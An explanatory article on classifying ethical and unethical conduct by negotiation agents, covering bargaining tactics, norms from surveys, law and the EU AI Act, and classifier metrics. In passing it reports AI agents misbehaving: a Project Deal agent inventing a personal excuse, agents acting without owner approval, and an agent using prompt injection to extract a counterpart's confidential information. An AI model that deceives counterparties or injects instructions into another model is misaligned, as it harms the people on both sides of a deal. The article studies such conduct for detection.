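# Automated classification of ethical and unethical conduct in negotiation and dialogue agents

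## Negotiating agents and the task of labelling their conduct

Automated classification of ethical and unethical conduct in negotiation uses a program, called a classifier, to sort what a bargaining agent does or says into a fixed set of categories, most simply "ethical" and "unethical". The agent may be a short script that raises its offer by five dollars a round, or a chatbot that haggles over the price of a sofa. The ethical questions, such as whether a seller may bluff, are much older than computers, and the technique is ordinary machine learning. Combining the two is hard, mostly because the facts that make a bargaining move dishonest are often not in the words of the move.

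### Agents that bargain

A negotiation agent is software that makes offers or exchanges messages to reach an agreement, for itself or for a user. The person or organisation it negotiates for is its principal. Economists also use "principal" in this sense. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents as autonomous software systems that perceive, reason and act in digital environments "on behalf of human principals", and include negotiation among the agents' tasks.

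Early agents exchanged only numbers. In the alternating-offers scheme, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed in 1982, one side proposes a division, the other accepts or makes a counteroffer, and both lose from delay. An offer can cover more than a price. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller bargain over a pair (q, T), where q is the quantity of goods and T is the total payment. An agent that can send only such pairs can ask for too much, but it cannot falsely claim to have another buyer, because the protocol has no field for that claim.

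*Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven datasets of negotiation talk. The largest, CraigslistBargain, holds 6,682 dialogues in which a buyer and a seller chat freely about the price of a listed item until they agree or one of them quits. Researchers built agents on such data for years before large language models made free-form haggling easy to automate. Liang and Xu note that Walmart now uses agents from the company Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. An agent called FishBargain haggles for individual sellers on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

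Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is the fullest public account of agents bargaining over real belongings. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude interview 69 of its employees about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Anthropic then wrote each person's answers into the instructions of a separate Claude agent. The agents negotiated in plain English, without a fixed protocol, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

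Talk affects how negotiating agents divide the surplus, which is the gain that a deal creates for the two sides together. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, some of them with numerical offers only. When GPT-5-mini agents could not use natural language, the buyer's share of the surplus rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. This result does not show that the talk was deceptive, but it does mean that a classifier restricted to the offers would miss part of the conduct that produced the split.

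### Why the conduct raises ethical questions

Each side of a sale has information the other would value, and the most valuable is usually its reservation price, the worst price it would still accept. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026), a technology vendor's account of its own demonstration, describes the standard case, in which a traveller has a maximum price, a hotel has a minimum, and neither wants to disclose its limit. In Cognizant's solution, a fixed program makes the binding decision instead of the language models, by comparing the buyer's mandate with a sealed bid. This removes most occasions for bluffing about price but does not prevent false descriptions of the room.

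Zhan and colleagues divide negotiations into distributive ones, where the parties split a fixed amount and one side's gain is the other's loss, and integrative ones, where both can gain by trading across several issues. In one integrative dataset, campsite neighbours with different priorities divide packages of food, water and firewood. A camper could pretend to need the firewood in order to receive more for giving it up. A bluff, meaning a false or misleading statement about one's own limits, preferences or alternatives, can therefore help a negotiator in both settings.

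Delegation adds a principal who may never read what the agent wrote. The agents in *Project Deal* never went back to their owners for approval, which Anthropic says is not how it thinks agents should operate in the real world. One agent, while arranging for a colleague to spend a day with its owner's dog, apologised for a late reply and blamed it on "moving into my new place". The model had made that up, and Anthropic suspects that it had slipped into playing a human online. Nobody lost anything by it, but the owner had no chance to remove the sentence. Other products involve the principal more. The columnist in The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes Meta's agent Muse asking permission before it phoned his or her internet provider to bargain over the bill, though approving a call does not tell the principal what the agent says on it.

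The people concerned also cannot be relied on to notice misconduct afterwards. In two runs of *Project Deal*, Anthropic randomly assigned each participant a stronger or a weaker model. When the stronger model sold an item in one run and the weaker model sold it in the other, the stronger model got $3.64 more on average. Participants with the stronger model rated the fairness of the deals at 4.05 on a seven-point scale, and those with the weaker model rated it at 4.06, where the midpoint of 4 meant even-handed. A worse price does not prove wrongdoing, but the ratings did not reflect the price gap in the records, and they would be a poor way to detect misconduct in the negotiations.

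The volume of transcripts also makes labelling difficult. Liang and Xu cite a competition run by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues that produced 182,812 negotiations between AI agents. At one minute per transcript, a person would need about 3,000 hours to read them. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times, an agent in one of those negotiations tried to extract confidential information from its counterpart by prompt injection, which means planting text meant to act as an instruction to the other model. The same article reports that Anthropic has asked law firms how lawyers represent a client while honouring fair outcomes, which suggests that the developers of these agents have not settled the norms either.

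Some negotiation agents serve their principals badly without necessarily wronging the other party. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports agents that overspent or made unreasonable deals for consumers and merchants. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did. An arithmetic check catches such contracts. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), in which agents traded books for employees, attributes the market's shortfall mostly to what the agents did not know about their owners' tastes. A label that did not separate these failures from wrongs against the other party would be of little use to a developer trying to fix either.

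### Five moves in the sale of a bicycle

The following example is invented. A woman is selling a bicycle. Her reservation price is $180, she has no other buyer, and she knows that one of the brakes is cracked. In the course of the sale she might make any of these moves:

| Move | What she does | The fact behind it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | asks $300 | she would accept $180 |
| (b) | says she cannot go below $250 | she would accept $180 |
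| (c) | says someone else has offered $260 | no one else has made an offer |
| (d) | says the brakes are fine | one brake is cracked |
| (e) | says nothing about the brakes | one brake is cracked |

Each is a tactic, a recognisable move in a negotiation. Moves (b) and (c) are bluffs, the first about her limit and the second about her alternatives. Move (d) is a false statement about the goods, and a buyer who relies on it could get hurt. Move (a) makes no claim about the world. Most people would probably rank (d) as the worst and see little wrong with (a), and researchers use questionnaires on the acceptability of bargaining tactics to test such guesses.

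She might instead have an agent write the messages. If her instructions give $180 as the floor and the agent writes (b), the agent has bluffed. If she told it that her floor is $250, the same sentence follows its instructions and the misstatement is hers. Liang and Xu point out that a firm can similarly prompt its agent to act as though delay cost the firm less than it does. Firms have a considerable incentive to do so, because the patience settings stated in the prompts accounted for 90% of the variation in the division of the surplus that their experimental design produced. If she never mentions the brakes and the agent writes (d) unprompted, the claim is the same sort of fabrication as the new home in the message about the dog. The buyer ends up with the same false belief whether it came from her or the agent.

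Real sales are harder to label. In *Project Deal*, a seller's agent said that a folding bicycle "needs a little TLC", while Anthropic calls the bicycle broken. An annotator (a person or model that labels examples) would have to know how broken it was to decide whether the description was disclosure or a polite form of (e). The buyer's agent claimed to have walked until its boots had holes in them. This was false, but its owner had asked it to talk like a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it is hard to believe that anyone was fooled.

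### Learning from labelled examples

Supervised classification starts with labelled examples. For instance, a builder might gather 2,000 messages from past second-hand bicycle sales and have annotators label each one "misleading" or "honest". The builder then turns each message into features, which are measured properties that the classifier takes as input, such as whether the message mentions a rival buyer and whether the price is well above what similar bicycles sell for. Modern text models do this step internally by converting the words into long lists of numbers.

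Training fits a rule to these examples. In one of the simplest versions each feature x has a weight w, and the program computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

where b is a constant and p, which always falls between 0 and 1, serves as the estimated probability that the message is misleading. The first weights are arbitrary and the first estimates bad. The training procedure compares each p with the label, shifts the weights a little in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this over the whole set until further shifts stop helping.

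Suppose the classifier ends with a weight of 1.2 for mentioning a rival buyer, 0.8 for a high price and a constant of −1.5 (invented figures again). A message with both features has s = 0.5 and p of about 0.62, which is above the cut-off of 0.5, so the classifier flags it. A message that mentions a rival buyer at an ordinary price has s = −0.3 and p of about 0.43, so it is not flagged.

The last step is to test the classifier on unseen messages, because a program that had merely memorised its training set would score perfectly on that set. The builder keeps some labelled messages out of training and compares the classifier's output on them with their labels, usually by precision, recall and F1.

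Move (c) scores 0.62 because it shares features with messages that tended to be labelled "misleading". The program never checks for the $260 offer. In the newest approach, the language-model judge, the builder gives a large language model written criteria and a transcript and asks for a rating or a label, without training it on examples from the task. The builder still needs labelled examples to test how well the judge works.

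### What the label attaches to

A label can attach to an offer, an action, a single message or a whole dialogue, and the choice determines which of the five moves a classifier could detect. Move (a) is an offer, and a program can compare $300 with the going price for similar bicycles. Moves (b), (c) and (d) are messages. Move (e) is an action that corresponds to no message in the chat, so an annotator can find it only by reading the whole dialogue, knowing the condition of the brakes, and noticing that nobody mentioned them.

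Existing datasets use both of the larger units, though seldom with ethical labels. In their survey, Zhan and colleagues describe work by Dutt and co-authors that labels each utterance in conversations about charity by whether it raises or attacks the "face", roughly the social standing, of speaker or listener. Yamaguchi and co-authors have models label entire negotiations as a success or a breakdown. The closest label to an ethical one in the survey comes from AntiScam, a set of 220 customer-service dialogues in which users try to judge, over a dozen or so turns, whether the other party is an attacker after their personal data.

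Whether a label applies to a single message or a whole dialogue also determines when it can be given. A single message can be labelled before the agent sends it. In the NegoCoach dataset, a coaching program monitored the chat and recommended tactics to the seller during the negotiation, and warnings could be delivered the same way. A label for a whole dialogue comes after the sale and does not identify which message was at fault.

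Scoring the outcome of a negotiation cannot replace labelling the agents' conduct. One common metric for bargaining agents defines fairness as the difference between the two sides' utilities, where an agent's utility is higher the closer the final price is to its target price. A seller who lies about the brakes still gets an excellent fairness score if the final price is halfway between the two targets.

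### Why the transcript is not enough

A second seller whose reservation price really is $250, and who really has an offer of $260, could write (b) and (c) word for word as the first seller did. The two transcripts would be identical, even though the first seller is bluffing and the second is reporting facts.

Zhan and colleagues define a negotiation dialogue task as a tuple (K, S, U, π, g). K is the information prepared for a negotiator in advance, such as preferences and demands; S is the sequence of strategies; U is the turns of the dialogue; π is the policy that picks the next step; and g is the goal. The two sellers differ in K, but their transcripts, U, are the same. A classifier that takes only U as input must therefore give both sellers the same label, however large it is and however long it is trained.

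Suppose 100 sellers send sentence (c) in otherwise identical chats, and 70 of them do have the rival offer. A rule based only on the text must give all 100 messages the same label, so it is wrong 30 times if it passes them and 70 times if it flags them. Over a large and varied collection, false claims might differ from true ones in wording, on average, and research on lie detection tests whether they do. But such differences would only indicate how likely a claim is to be false, without settling whether a particular seller's claim is.

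A longer transcript sometimes helps reveal a bluff. If the first seller says she cannot go below $250 and accepts $190 ten minutes later, the dialogue contradicts her, but only because the buyer held out. Had he believed her and paid $250, the transcript would contain no contradiction. A training set labelled from contradictions alone would therefore miss the bluffs that worked.

Better labels require access to K. Experimenters have it when they assign the private facts themselves, as Liang and Xu did when they told each buyer its demand type. Even then, the relevant fact may be missing. CraigslistBargain gives the buyer a private target price, which is what the buyer hopes to pay, but sets no upper limit against which to check the claim "I can't go higher." Outside the laboratory, access depends on who runs the classifier. The seller's own software can compare (b) with the $180 in its instructions,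 but the buyer's software cannot. For (d), both may need a person to test the brakes.

An ethical classifier is thus a middle step in a longer process, as move (c) illustrates. The process begins with a norm, here that a seller should not invent rival offers. An annotator labels past messages against this norm, or the labels come from a known fact about the seller. The features given to the program may cover the sentence alone, the whole chat, or the chat together with the seller's instructions. A model maps these features to a verdict, such as "misleading, 0.62". In response to the verdict, the seller's agent might drop the sentence, ask its principal whether the $260 offer exists, or send the message anyway and keep a record for someone to review.

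## How a tactic comes to be labelled unethical

To mark move (c) as misleading, an annotator needs a norm that sellers should not invent rival offers. The builder of a classifier can take norms from surveys of negotiators, ethical argument, law, or the principal whose agent is bargaining. In the bicycle sale, norms from nearly all these sources permit the high asking price and prohibit the lie about the brakes, but they differ on the false limit, the invented offer and the silence.

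### What negotiators accept

Surveys take the norm from the opinions of people who bargain. In *Drawing the Line*, Anton (1990) used a questionnaire about four types of untrue statement to test whether people saw the types as distinct, whether the types formed a continuum, and whether respondents could collectively draw a line on it between ethical and unethical behaviour. Respondents could draw the line, and Anton reports a consensus of moral intuition. Changing Minds' *Deception in Negotiation*, a page on a popular website, lists the four types from most to least acceptable as misrepresentation, bluffing, deception and falsification. Its example of misrepresentation is a buyer who pleads poverty and shows a thin wallet while keeping more money in another pocket. The seller's false limit in move (b) is much the same trick, so it would belong at the most acceptable end of the list.

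Roy Lewicki and Robert Robinson published more detailed ratings in *Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics* (1998). They had 1,056 MBA students at Harvard and Ohio State rate 18 tactics from 1 to 7, with higher numbers meaning more appropriate. According to Ohio State University's press release about the study, *MBA Students Have Clear Ideas Of What Is Ethical In Negotiations* (1998), the students gave 5.84 to an opening demand far above what one hopes to settle for, and 1.99 to intentionally misrepresenting facts to support one's position. Move (a) is such an opening demand. Moves (c) and (d) both misrepresent facts, although students who gave misrepresentation in general a low rating might have judged an invented buyer less harshly than a misrepresentation about a brake.

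Two years later, *Extending and Testing a Five Factor Model of Ethical and Unethical Bargaining Tactics* (Robinson, Lewicki and Donahue, 2000) introduced the questionnaire that later researchers adapted for software agents. MBA students on a semester-long negotiation course rated 30 deceptive tactics on a seven-point scale of appropriateness. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items the same people tend to rate alike, gave five categories: traditional competitive bargaining, attacking an opponent's network, misrepresentation or lying, misuse of information, and false promises. The researchers then cut the list to 16 items and called it the Self-reported Inappropriate Negotiation Strategies (SINS) scale.

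The five categories would make convenient class names for a dataset, but factor analysis only finds which tactics people rate alike. The builder still has to choose the rating below which a tactic counts as unethical. The schemes also use the same names for different tactics. "Misrepresentation" is the mildest of the four untruths on the Changing Minds list, while in SINS it is the category for lying. Croson, Boles and Murnighan's *Deception and Retribution in Repeated Ultimatum Bargaining* uses it for presenting a highly desirable outcome as the only one the negotiator might accept, which is move (b), and reserves "bluffing" for promises and threats that the negotiator will not carry out. A builder who merged labels from two of these schemes by name would put different tactics under the same label.

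Even two summaries of the 1998 survey seem to disagree about move (b). Ohio State University's press release reports that students thought it fine to bluff about the deal they would accept. *Conflict Frames and the Use of Deception* (Schweitzer, DeChurch and Gibson, 2005) lists hiding one's bottom line as acceptable but bluffing as unacceptable. The disagreement may come from the word "hiding". A seller can hide a limit of $180 by declining to name it or by saying that it is $250, and a respondent could approve of the refusal but not the lie.

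Answers also vary between groups of respondents. Harvard students accepted most tactics more readily than Ohio State students did, and Americans more readily than students from elsewhere. Women were more averse to questionable tactics than men in both surveys. These differences are unlikely to change the label for an opening demand, which averaged 5.84, but a tactic with an average near 4 could get a different label if the builder recruited annotators from a different business school.

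An average can also hide a split between two groups. In *The ethical profile of global marketing negotiators*, Al-Khatib, Al-Habib and colleagues (2016) surveyed 995 marketing executives from six countries and used cluster analysis to group those with similar answers. They named the two resulting groups "principled" and "corrupt". The corrupt negotiators were more Machiavellian, more opportunistic, less idealistic and more inclined to moral relativism, and they viewed unethical tactics more favourably. The label "corrupt" is strong, given that participants only reported their opinions, and the researchers had already classed the tactics as unethical when they compared the groups. Still, if annotators divide in this way, a majority vote on a disputed tactic mostly reflects which group was larger.

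### Poker, idealism and reputation

Opinion polls do not establish whether the majority is right. Debate on that question usually starts with Albert Carr's article *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, which Harvard Business Review published in 1968. Carr compares business to poker, as Morris explains in *Ethics*, a teaching paper on representative negotiation. A poker player may bluff a friend out of a pot, but may not keep an ace up a sleeve or mark the cards. Carr holds that business also has the ethics of a game, which differ from those of religion, so a bluff that would be wrong at home can be proper at work.

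The argument depends on both sides playing the same game. Morris reports a test by David Lax and James Sebenius, who ask whether everyone knows and accepts the rules and whether everyone is free to enter and leave. Two dealers who trade bicycles every week might pass. A student buying a first bicycle from an advertisement may not know that "I can't go below $250" is supposed to be a conventional move, and someone who needs the bicycle for work on Monday is not very free to leave. Morris adds that people who think of negotiation as poker may keep playing it that way against people who never agreed to play.

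Some people who like the analogy also disapprove of move (b). In 1980 the legal scholar James White called misleading an opponent about one's settling point the essence of negotiation. But by Morris's account, White accepted exaggerating the value of a case and making demands the client cares little about in order to trade them away, while rejecting an outright lie about the client's limit. On that view, the woman with the bicycle may ask $300 and let the buyer draw the wrong conclusion, but she may not lie about the lowest price she would accept.

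Richard Shell, who writes on bargaining ethics, divides negotiators into three schools and sets obedience to the law as the minimum standard. Carr belongs to the poker school. Idealists hold that bargaining is an ordinary part of social life, so the ethics that apply at home also apply to a sale. An idealist would therefore reject both bluffs and the silence about the brakes, since few people would let a relative ride away on that bicycle without warning them. Pragmatists object to deception because the loss of credibility outweighs the gain.

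Morris does not regard the pragmatist's reason as an ethical one, because whether a person will be caught is a matter of prudence. Labels based on that reason would also be odd. The buyer will soon discover the cracked brake but may never learn that the $260 offer was imaginary, so a pragmatist has more reason to avoid (d) than (c). The pragmatist's reason is weaker still if the buyer and seller will never meet again. A builder who wanted pragmatist labels would need to record the chance of discovery and the prospect of future business, and a chat transcript often contains neither.

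*Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier* (Dees and Cramton, 1991) grounds moral obligations in trust that others will follow the same rules. Without grounds for that trust, the obligation weakens. The paper's main example is deception about the terms one would settle for. This account explains better than Carr or the idealists do why decent people feel torn about (b). It also makes the label depend on how everyone else in the market behaves. If most sellers' agents bluffed about their limits, the rest would have a weaker duty not to bluff, which is awkward for anyone writing a standard for agents.

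### Fraud, lawyers' rules and the EU AI Act

Law seems a firmer source of labels because its rules are written down. In American common law, fraudulent misrepresentation requires a false statement of material fact, meaning a fact that would matter to a reasonable person's decision. The speaker must know that the statement is false, or not care whether it is true, and must intend the other person to act on it. The other person must justifiably rely on the statement and suffer a loss.

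Move (d) has all of these elements if the buyer believes the seller, pays, and then has to replace the brake. If he inspects the bicycle and walks away, her message is the same, but he has neither relied on it nor lost anything. The legal label can therefore depend on events that have not yet happened when a classifier screens a message before the agent sends it. A builder would have to label the statement as if the buyer were going to believe it.

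An invented offer can also count as fraud. In Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp. (1952), the highest court of Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had made up a rival offer for the lease. Silence is usually lawful unless the silent party has a duty to disclose, but courts have found such duties. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Is It Legal to Lie in Negotiations?* cites a Colorado case that the Wall Street Journal reported in 1990, under a headline saying that companies must disclose shaky finances to some job applicants. According to the standard restatement of American contract law, which the same article quotes, the general duty of good faith does not cover bad faith in negotiation.

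Professional codes can be stricter than fraud law, since a lawyer can break a rule without anyone suffering a loss. Model Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association (ABA) forbids a lawyer representing a client from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to someone else. Under the commentary on the rule, lawyers generally have no duty to volunteer facts to the other side. The second comment, which Morris quotes, adds an exception relevant to (b): under accepted conventions in negotiation, people ordinarily do not take "estimates of price or value", or a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact. A lawyer who said for a client that $250 was the lowest acceptable price would ordinarily be within the rule. In 2006 the ABA's ethics committee applied the same reasoning to statements about a party's goals and willingness to compromise. The dispute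 resolution scholar Kimberlee Kovach objected that this allowed deceit under the name of puffery.

The business school professor Leigh Thompson starts from almost the same wording as the ABA but reaches the opposite label. *Negotiation Tips* defines a lie as a knowing misrepresentation of a material fact, and counts a false "this is my final offer" as one. Thompson also estimates that the statement is untrue about 90% of the time. If that estimate is roughly right, a classifier using this definition could flag every "final offer" without reading the rest of the chat and be correct about nine times out of ten. Under the ABA's comment, nearly all of those flags would be false positives.

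Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead the person to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

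The harm condition probably excludes moves (b) and (c), because paying $70 too much for a bicycle is hard to call significant harm. A crash would be significant harm, so (d) could fall under the ban if an agent wrote it, but not if the seller typed it herself, since no AI system would be involved. If an agent made up the claim without being told to, it is debatable whether the technique was "purposefully" deceptive. The Act also exempts private individuals from a deployer's duties when they use an AI system for purely personal purposes, but this exemption does not cover the company that supplied the agent.

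### What principals authorise

The principal also has a claim to set the standard, because the agent acts in the principal's name. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) adapted SINS into a questionnaire called the Agent Negotiation Tactics Inventory. Respondents rate 17 things that an agent might do from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The researchers ran three studies with American workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

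In the three studies, tough bargaining received average ratings of 5.0 to 5.2, withholding information 5.1 to 5.2, and misrepresentation only 3.5 to 3.8. The misrepresentation items include exaggerating one's alternatives, which is close to move (c). The withholding items concern priorities, bottom lines and information that would strengthen the opponent, and the respondents were probably not thinking of an accident. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that silence about the brakes is more acceptable than inventing a buyer.

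Negative emotion, such as strategic anger or disappointment, had the lowest ratings, from 3.2 to 3.7. This seems at odds with *Lying and Smiling* (Fulmer, Barry and Long, 2009), which found that people judged emotional deception more appropriate than deception about needs or preferences. The difference may be partly because Mell and colleagues rate positive emotion separately. Giving the opponent the impression that the agent cares about his or her welfare belongs to a group that scored about 5, and the researchers treat it as building rapport and leave it out of their deception score. That seems generous, because a scripted agent that conveys this impression misleads someone about as much as one that pretends to be disappointed.

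The deception score averages the items on misrepresentation, withholding and negative emotion. In the first study, 741 people imagined negotiating for something important, such as a car or a home. The researchers told some that they would program an agent and the rest that they would negotiate for themselves. Those programming an agent endorsed deception more, scoring 4.17 against 3.86. In the second study, with 173 people, the scores were 4.00 and 3.74, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .18).

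By contrast, earlier work by Celso de Melo and co-authors found that people treated others more fairly through an agent than in person. Participants in that work specified the agent's response to every possible offer. Mell and colleagues suggest that this made people think harder about fairness, while general permissions are easier to rationalise.

Negotiators with more experience also endorsed deception more, with correlations of .16 in the first study and .31 in the second. The link was clear among people who imagined negotiating for themselves, but among those programming an agent it was weaker and not statistically significant in either study.

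The third study changed people's experience directly. Its 190 participants filled in the questionnaire as instructions for their own agent, then spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent they believed was another participant's but which the researchers had written. Some of these opponents opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while others made fair offers throughout, and each type came in a polite and a rude version. None lied or withheld information. Afterwards the participants could revise their instructions.

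| Opponent's offers | Deception score before | Deception score after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tough | 4.10 | 4.32 | .16 |
| Fair | 4.30 | 3.99 | .03 |

The two groups moved apart by a statistically significant amount (p = .02), while the opponent's manners made no reliable difference. Mell and colleagues stress that tough opponents make people more willing to deceive. Their figures better support the claim that fair opponents make people less willing, since the rise after a tough negotiation was not significant by itself. The average shift was only 0.2 to 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, which is too small to turn a firm refusal into an instruction to lie but could matter for a tactic near the midpoint.

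Authorising a tactic is also different from judging it ethical. A label that comes from the principal shows whether the agent stayed within its instructions, but it leaves out the view of the person on the other side, who may disagree. Schweitzer and colleagues cite evidence that the targets of deception take active lies more seriously than omissions, but a buyer who ends up with a cracked brake is unlikely to mind the omission less because the seller authorised it.

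### The bicycle sale under eight standards

The entries below are interpretations, since no court or committee has ruled on this bicycle sale and no questionnaire has included it. In the row for the ABA's rule, a lawyer is negotiating for the seller, and in the row for the EU AI Act, an AI agent is.

| Standard | (a) asks $300 | (b) false limit | (c) invented offer | (d) "brakes are fine" | (e) silence about brakes |
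|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, 1998 | accept | unclear | reject | reject | unclear |
| Principals in Mell and colleagues | accept | unclear | lean against | lean against | accept |
| Poker school | accept | accept | accept unless fraud | reject as fraud | accept if lawful |
| Pragmatist school | accept | risky | risky | reject | reject |
| Idealist school | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
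| American fraud law | lawful | usually lawful | can be fraud | fraud if the buyer relies on it and loses | usually lawful |
| ABA Model Rule 4.1 | allowed | ordinarily allowed | probably forbidden | forbidden | usually allowed |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | allowed | probably allowed | probably allowed | possibly banned | unclear |

Answers vary most on move (b), even though sellers often misstate their limits. For the principals, (b) is unclear because stating a false limit both hides the bottom line, which the questionnaire counts as withholding, and misrepresents one's goals and interests, which the questionnaire treats separately.

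### Naming the standard

A label of "unethical" has no definite meaning unless the dataset's documentation states which standard the annotators applied. Suppose a builder trains a classifier on idealist labels and then tests it on labels based on the ABA's comment. Every time the classifier flags a false statement about a negotiator's limit, as it was trained to do, the test will count a false positive. The measured precision will be poor, and the builder may spend weeks trying to fix a classifier that learned its training labels correctly. Two careful annotators who apply different standards will also disagree, which makes annotator agreement harder to use as a check on the labels.

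It helps to record the facts of a message separately from the verdict. For (b), an annotator could note that the claim concerns the seller's limit, that it is false, and that the seller knew it was false. Another column would hold the verdict and the standard used, for instance "allowed, ABA comment" or "rejected, idealist". If the developer later moves the agent from negotiations between lawyers to sales to the public, only the verdict needs to change. A company can use its own code of conduct as the standard if the code is specific enough to turn into rules. Whether any standard is the correct one is a philosophical question that this method does not settle.

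A yes-or-no label also doesn't record the size of a lie. Schweitzer and colleagues had 111 pairs play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by competing but both do better if they cooperate. Players chose among seven increasingly competitive actions, and one player could send the other a message first, so the researchers could measure both whether a player deceived and by how much. Deception distorted the other player's beliefs, raised the deceiver's profit and lowered the victim's. In the bicycle sale, a seller with a limit of $180 who claims it is $190 and one who claims it is $250 would get the same label under most of the standards above, although the buyer could lose far more from the second claim.

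In the same experiment, players who approached the game as something to win used more of the legitimate competitive tactics and also more deception, so the two tended to occur together. A classifier trained on such players could learn to treat hard bargaining as a sign of lying, and would then flag an honest seller for asking $300. To prevent this, the builder needs plenty of training examples of people who bargain hard and tell the truth.

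## Measuring whether a classifier is right

A classifier can make two kinds of error on the messages held out for testing. A false positive, or false alarm, is an ethical message that the classifier flags. A false negative, or miss, is an unethical message that it doesn't flag. The most familiar measure, accuracy, is the percentage of messages classified correctly. It gives both errors the same weight, so when unethical messages are rare, accuracy can be high even for a classifier that catches none of them.

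### One classifier and 10,000 messages

Suppose that agents send 10,000 messages, that 5% of these are unethical under the builder's chosen standard, and that the classifier is right about 90% of each kind. The figures are invented. A table of verdicts against labels is called a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 450 true positives (TP) | 50 false negatives (FN) | 500 |
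| Ethical | 950 false positives (FP) | 8,550 true negatives (TN) | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts. The last column below gives the results for a program that answers "ethical" every time.

| Measure | Formula | Classifier | Always "ethical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all messages | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.32 | undefined |
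| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | 0 |
| F1, unethical class | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.47 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | average of the F1 scores of both classes | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Cohen's kappa | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) | 0.43 | 0 |

The useless program has higher accuracy than the classifier. The classifier finds nine in ten of the unethical messages, but about two in three of its 1,400 flags are false alarms. F1 combines precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two. Its formula leaves out true negatives, so the 8,550 easy messages that the classifier correctly left unflagged cannot inflate it.

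Macro F1 gives the rare class as much weight as the common one. Here it averages the classifier's F1 of 0.47 on unethical messages with its 0.94 on ethical ones. The gap between classes can be wide in practice. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) trained the language model BERT to find moral values in tweets. For the value of authority, its F1 on a 100-point scale was 93.0 for tweets in which the value was absent, 40.8 for tweets that expressed it positively and 38.1 for tweets about its violation. The macro F1 of 57.3 is a fairer summary than the 93.0, but it still hides how poorly the model did on the tweets it was meant to find.

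Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance. The classifier flags 14% of messages and 5% are unethical, so if it assigned its flags at random, it would agree with the labels on 0.14 × 0.05 + 0.86 × 0.95 = 0.824 of them. Its actual agreement is 0.90, which gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.824) / (1 − 0.824) = 0.43. Researchers devised kappa for pairs of annotators, and *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) explains that it also works for a classifier, with the system and the true labels treated as the two annotators. Macro F1 does not fully correct for chance, which is why the useless program still gets 0.49. However, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) reports that an extra error can sometimes raise kappa.

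### Rare misconduct and false alarms

The low precision comes mostly from the base rate. There are 19 ethical messages for every unethical one, so even a small error rate among them produces a lot of false alarms. The same classifier, still right about 90% of each kind, would give these results in other markets:

| Base rate | Flags per 10,000 messages | Correct flags | Precision | F1, unethical class |
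|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 14% | 2,120 | 1,260 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 1,400 | 450 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 1,080 | 90 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A builder who tests on equal numbers of honest and misleading messages will therefore report a precision of 0.90, but precision may be much lower after launch if misleading messages are rarer in actual use. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) works through a similar case in which precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008 as the base rate falls from 50% to 0.1%. Recall and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ethical messages that the classifier flags, do not change with the base rate in these examples. A report that gives both lets readers work out the precision for their own market from its base rate.

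Croson and colleagues measured how often people deceive each other in bargaining by having 220 business students play four rounds of the ultimatum game in pairs in a laboratory. In each round, a proposer offered a responder part of a sum between $13 and $47. A responder who refused got a small fixed payment and left the proposer with nothing. The responder could send a message before the offer, and the proposer could send one with it, so each role had 440 opportunities to deceive. Proposers deceived in 60 of these (13.6%) and responders in 61 (13.9%).

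These rates depend on what counts as deception and when it is measured. Outright lies, such as naming a wrong figure for the sum, made up 71 of the 121 deceptions, and a label restricted to them would have a base rate of 8%. Players deceived each other in 18% of the opportunities in the first two rounds and just under 10% in the last two. They also deceived more when the sum was private. On a scale from 0 (no deception) to 2 (an outright lie), proposers averaged 0.07 when the responder knew the sum and 0.33 or more when the responder did not. Sellers in real markets nearly always have private information, which would push the rate up, but unlike these players, they seldom deal anonymously with someone they will never knowingly meet. The 14% is a rough guide to how often people deceive, and software agents may differ. The 5% in the invented case is close to the share of lies among messages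 in the board game Diplomacy.

### From a message to a dialogue

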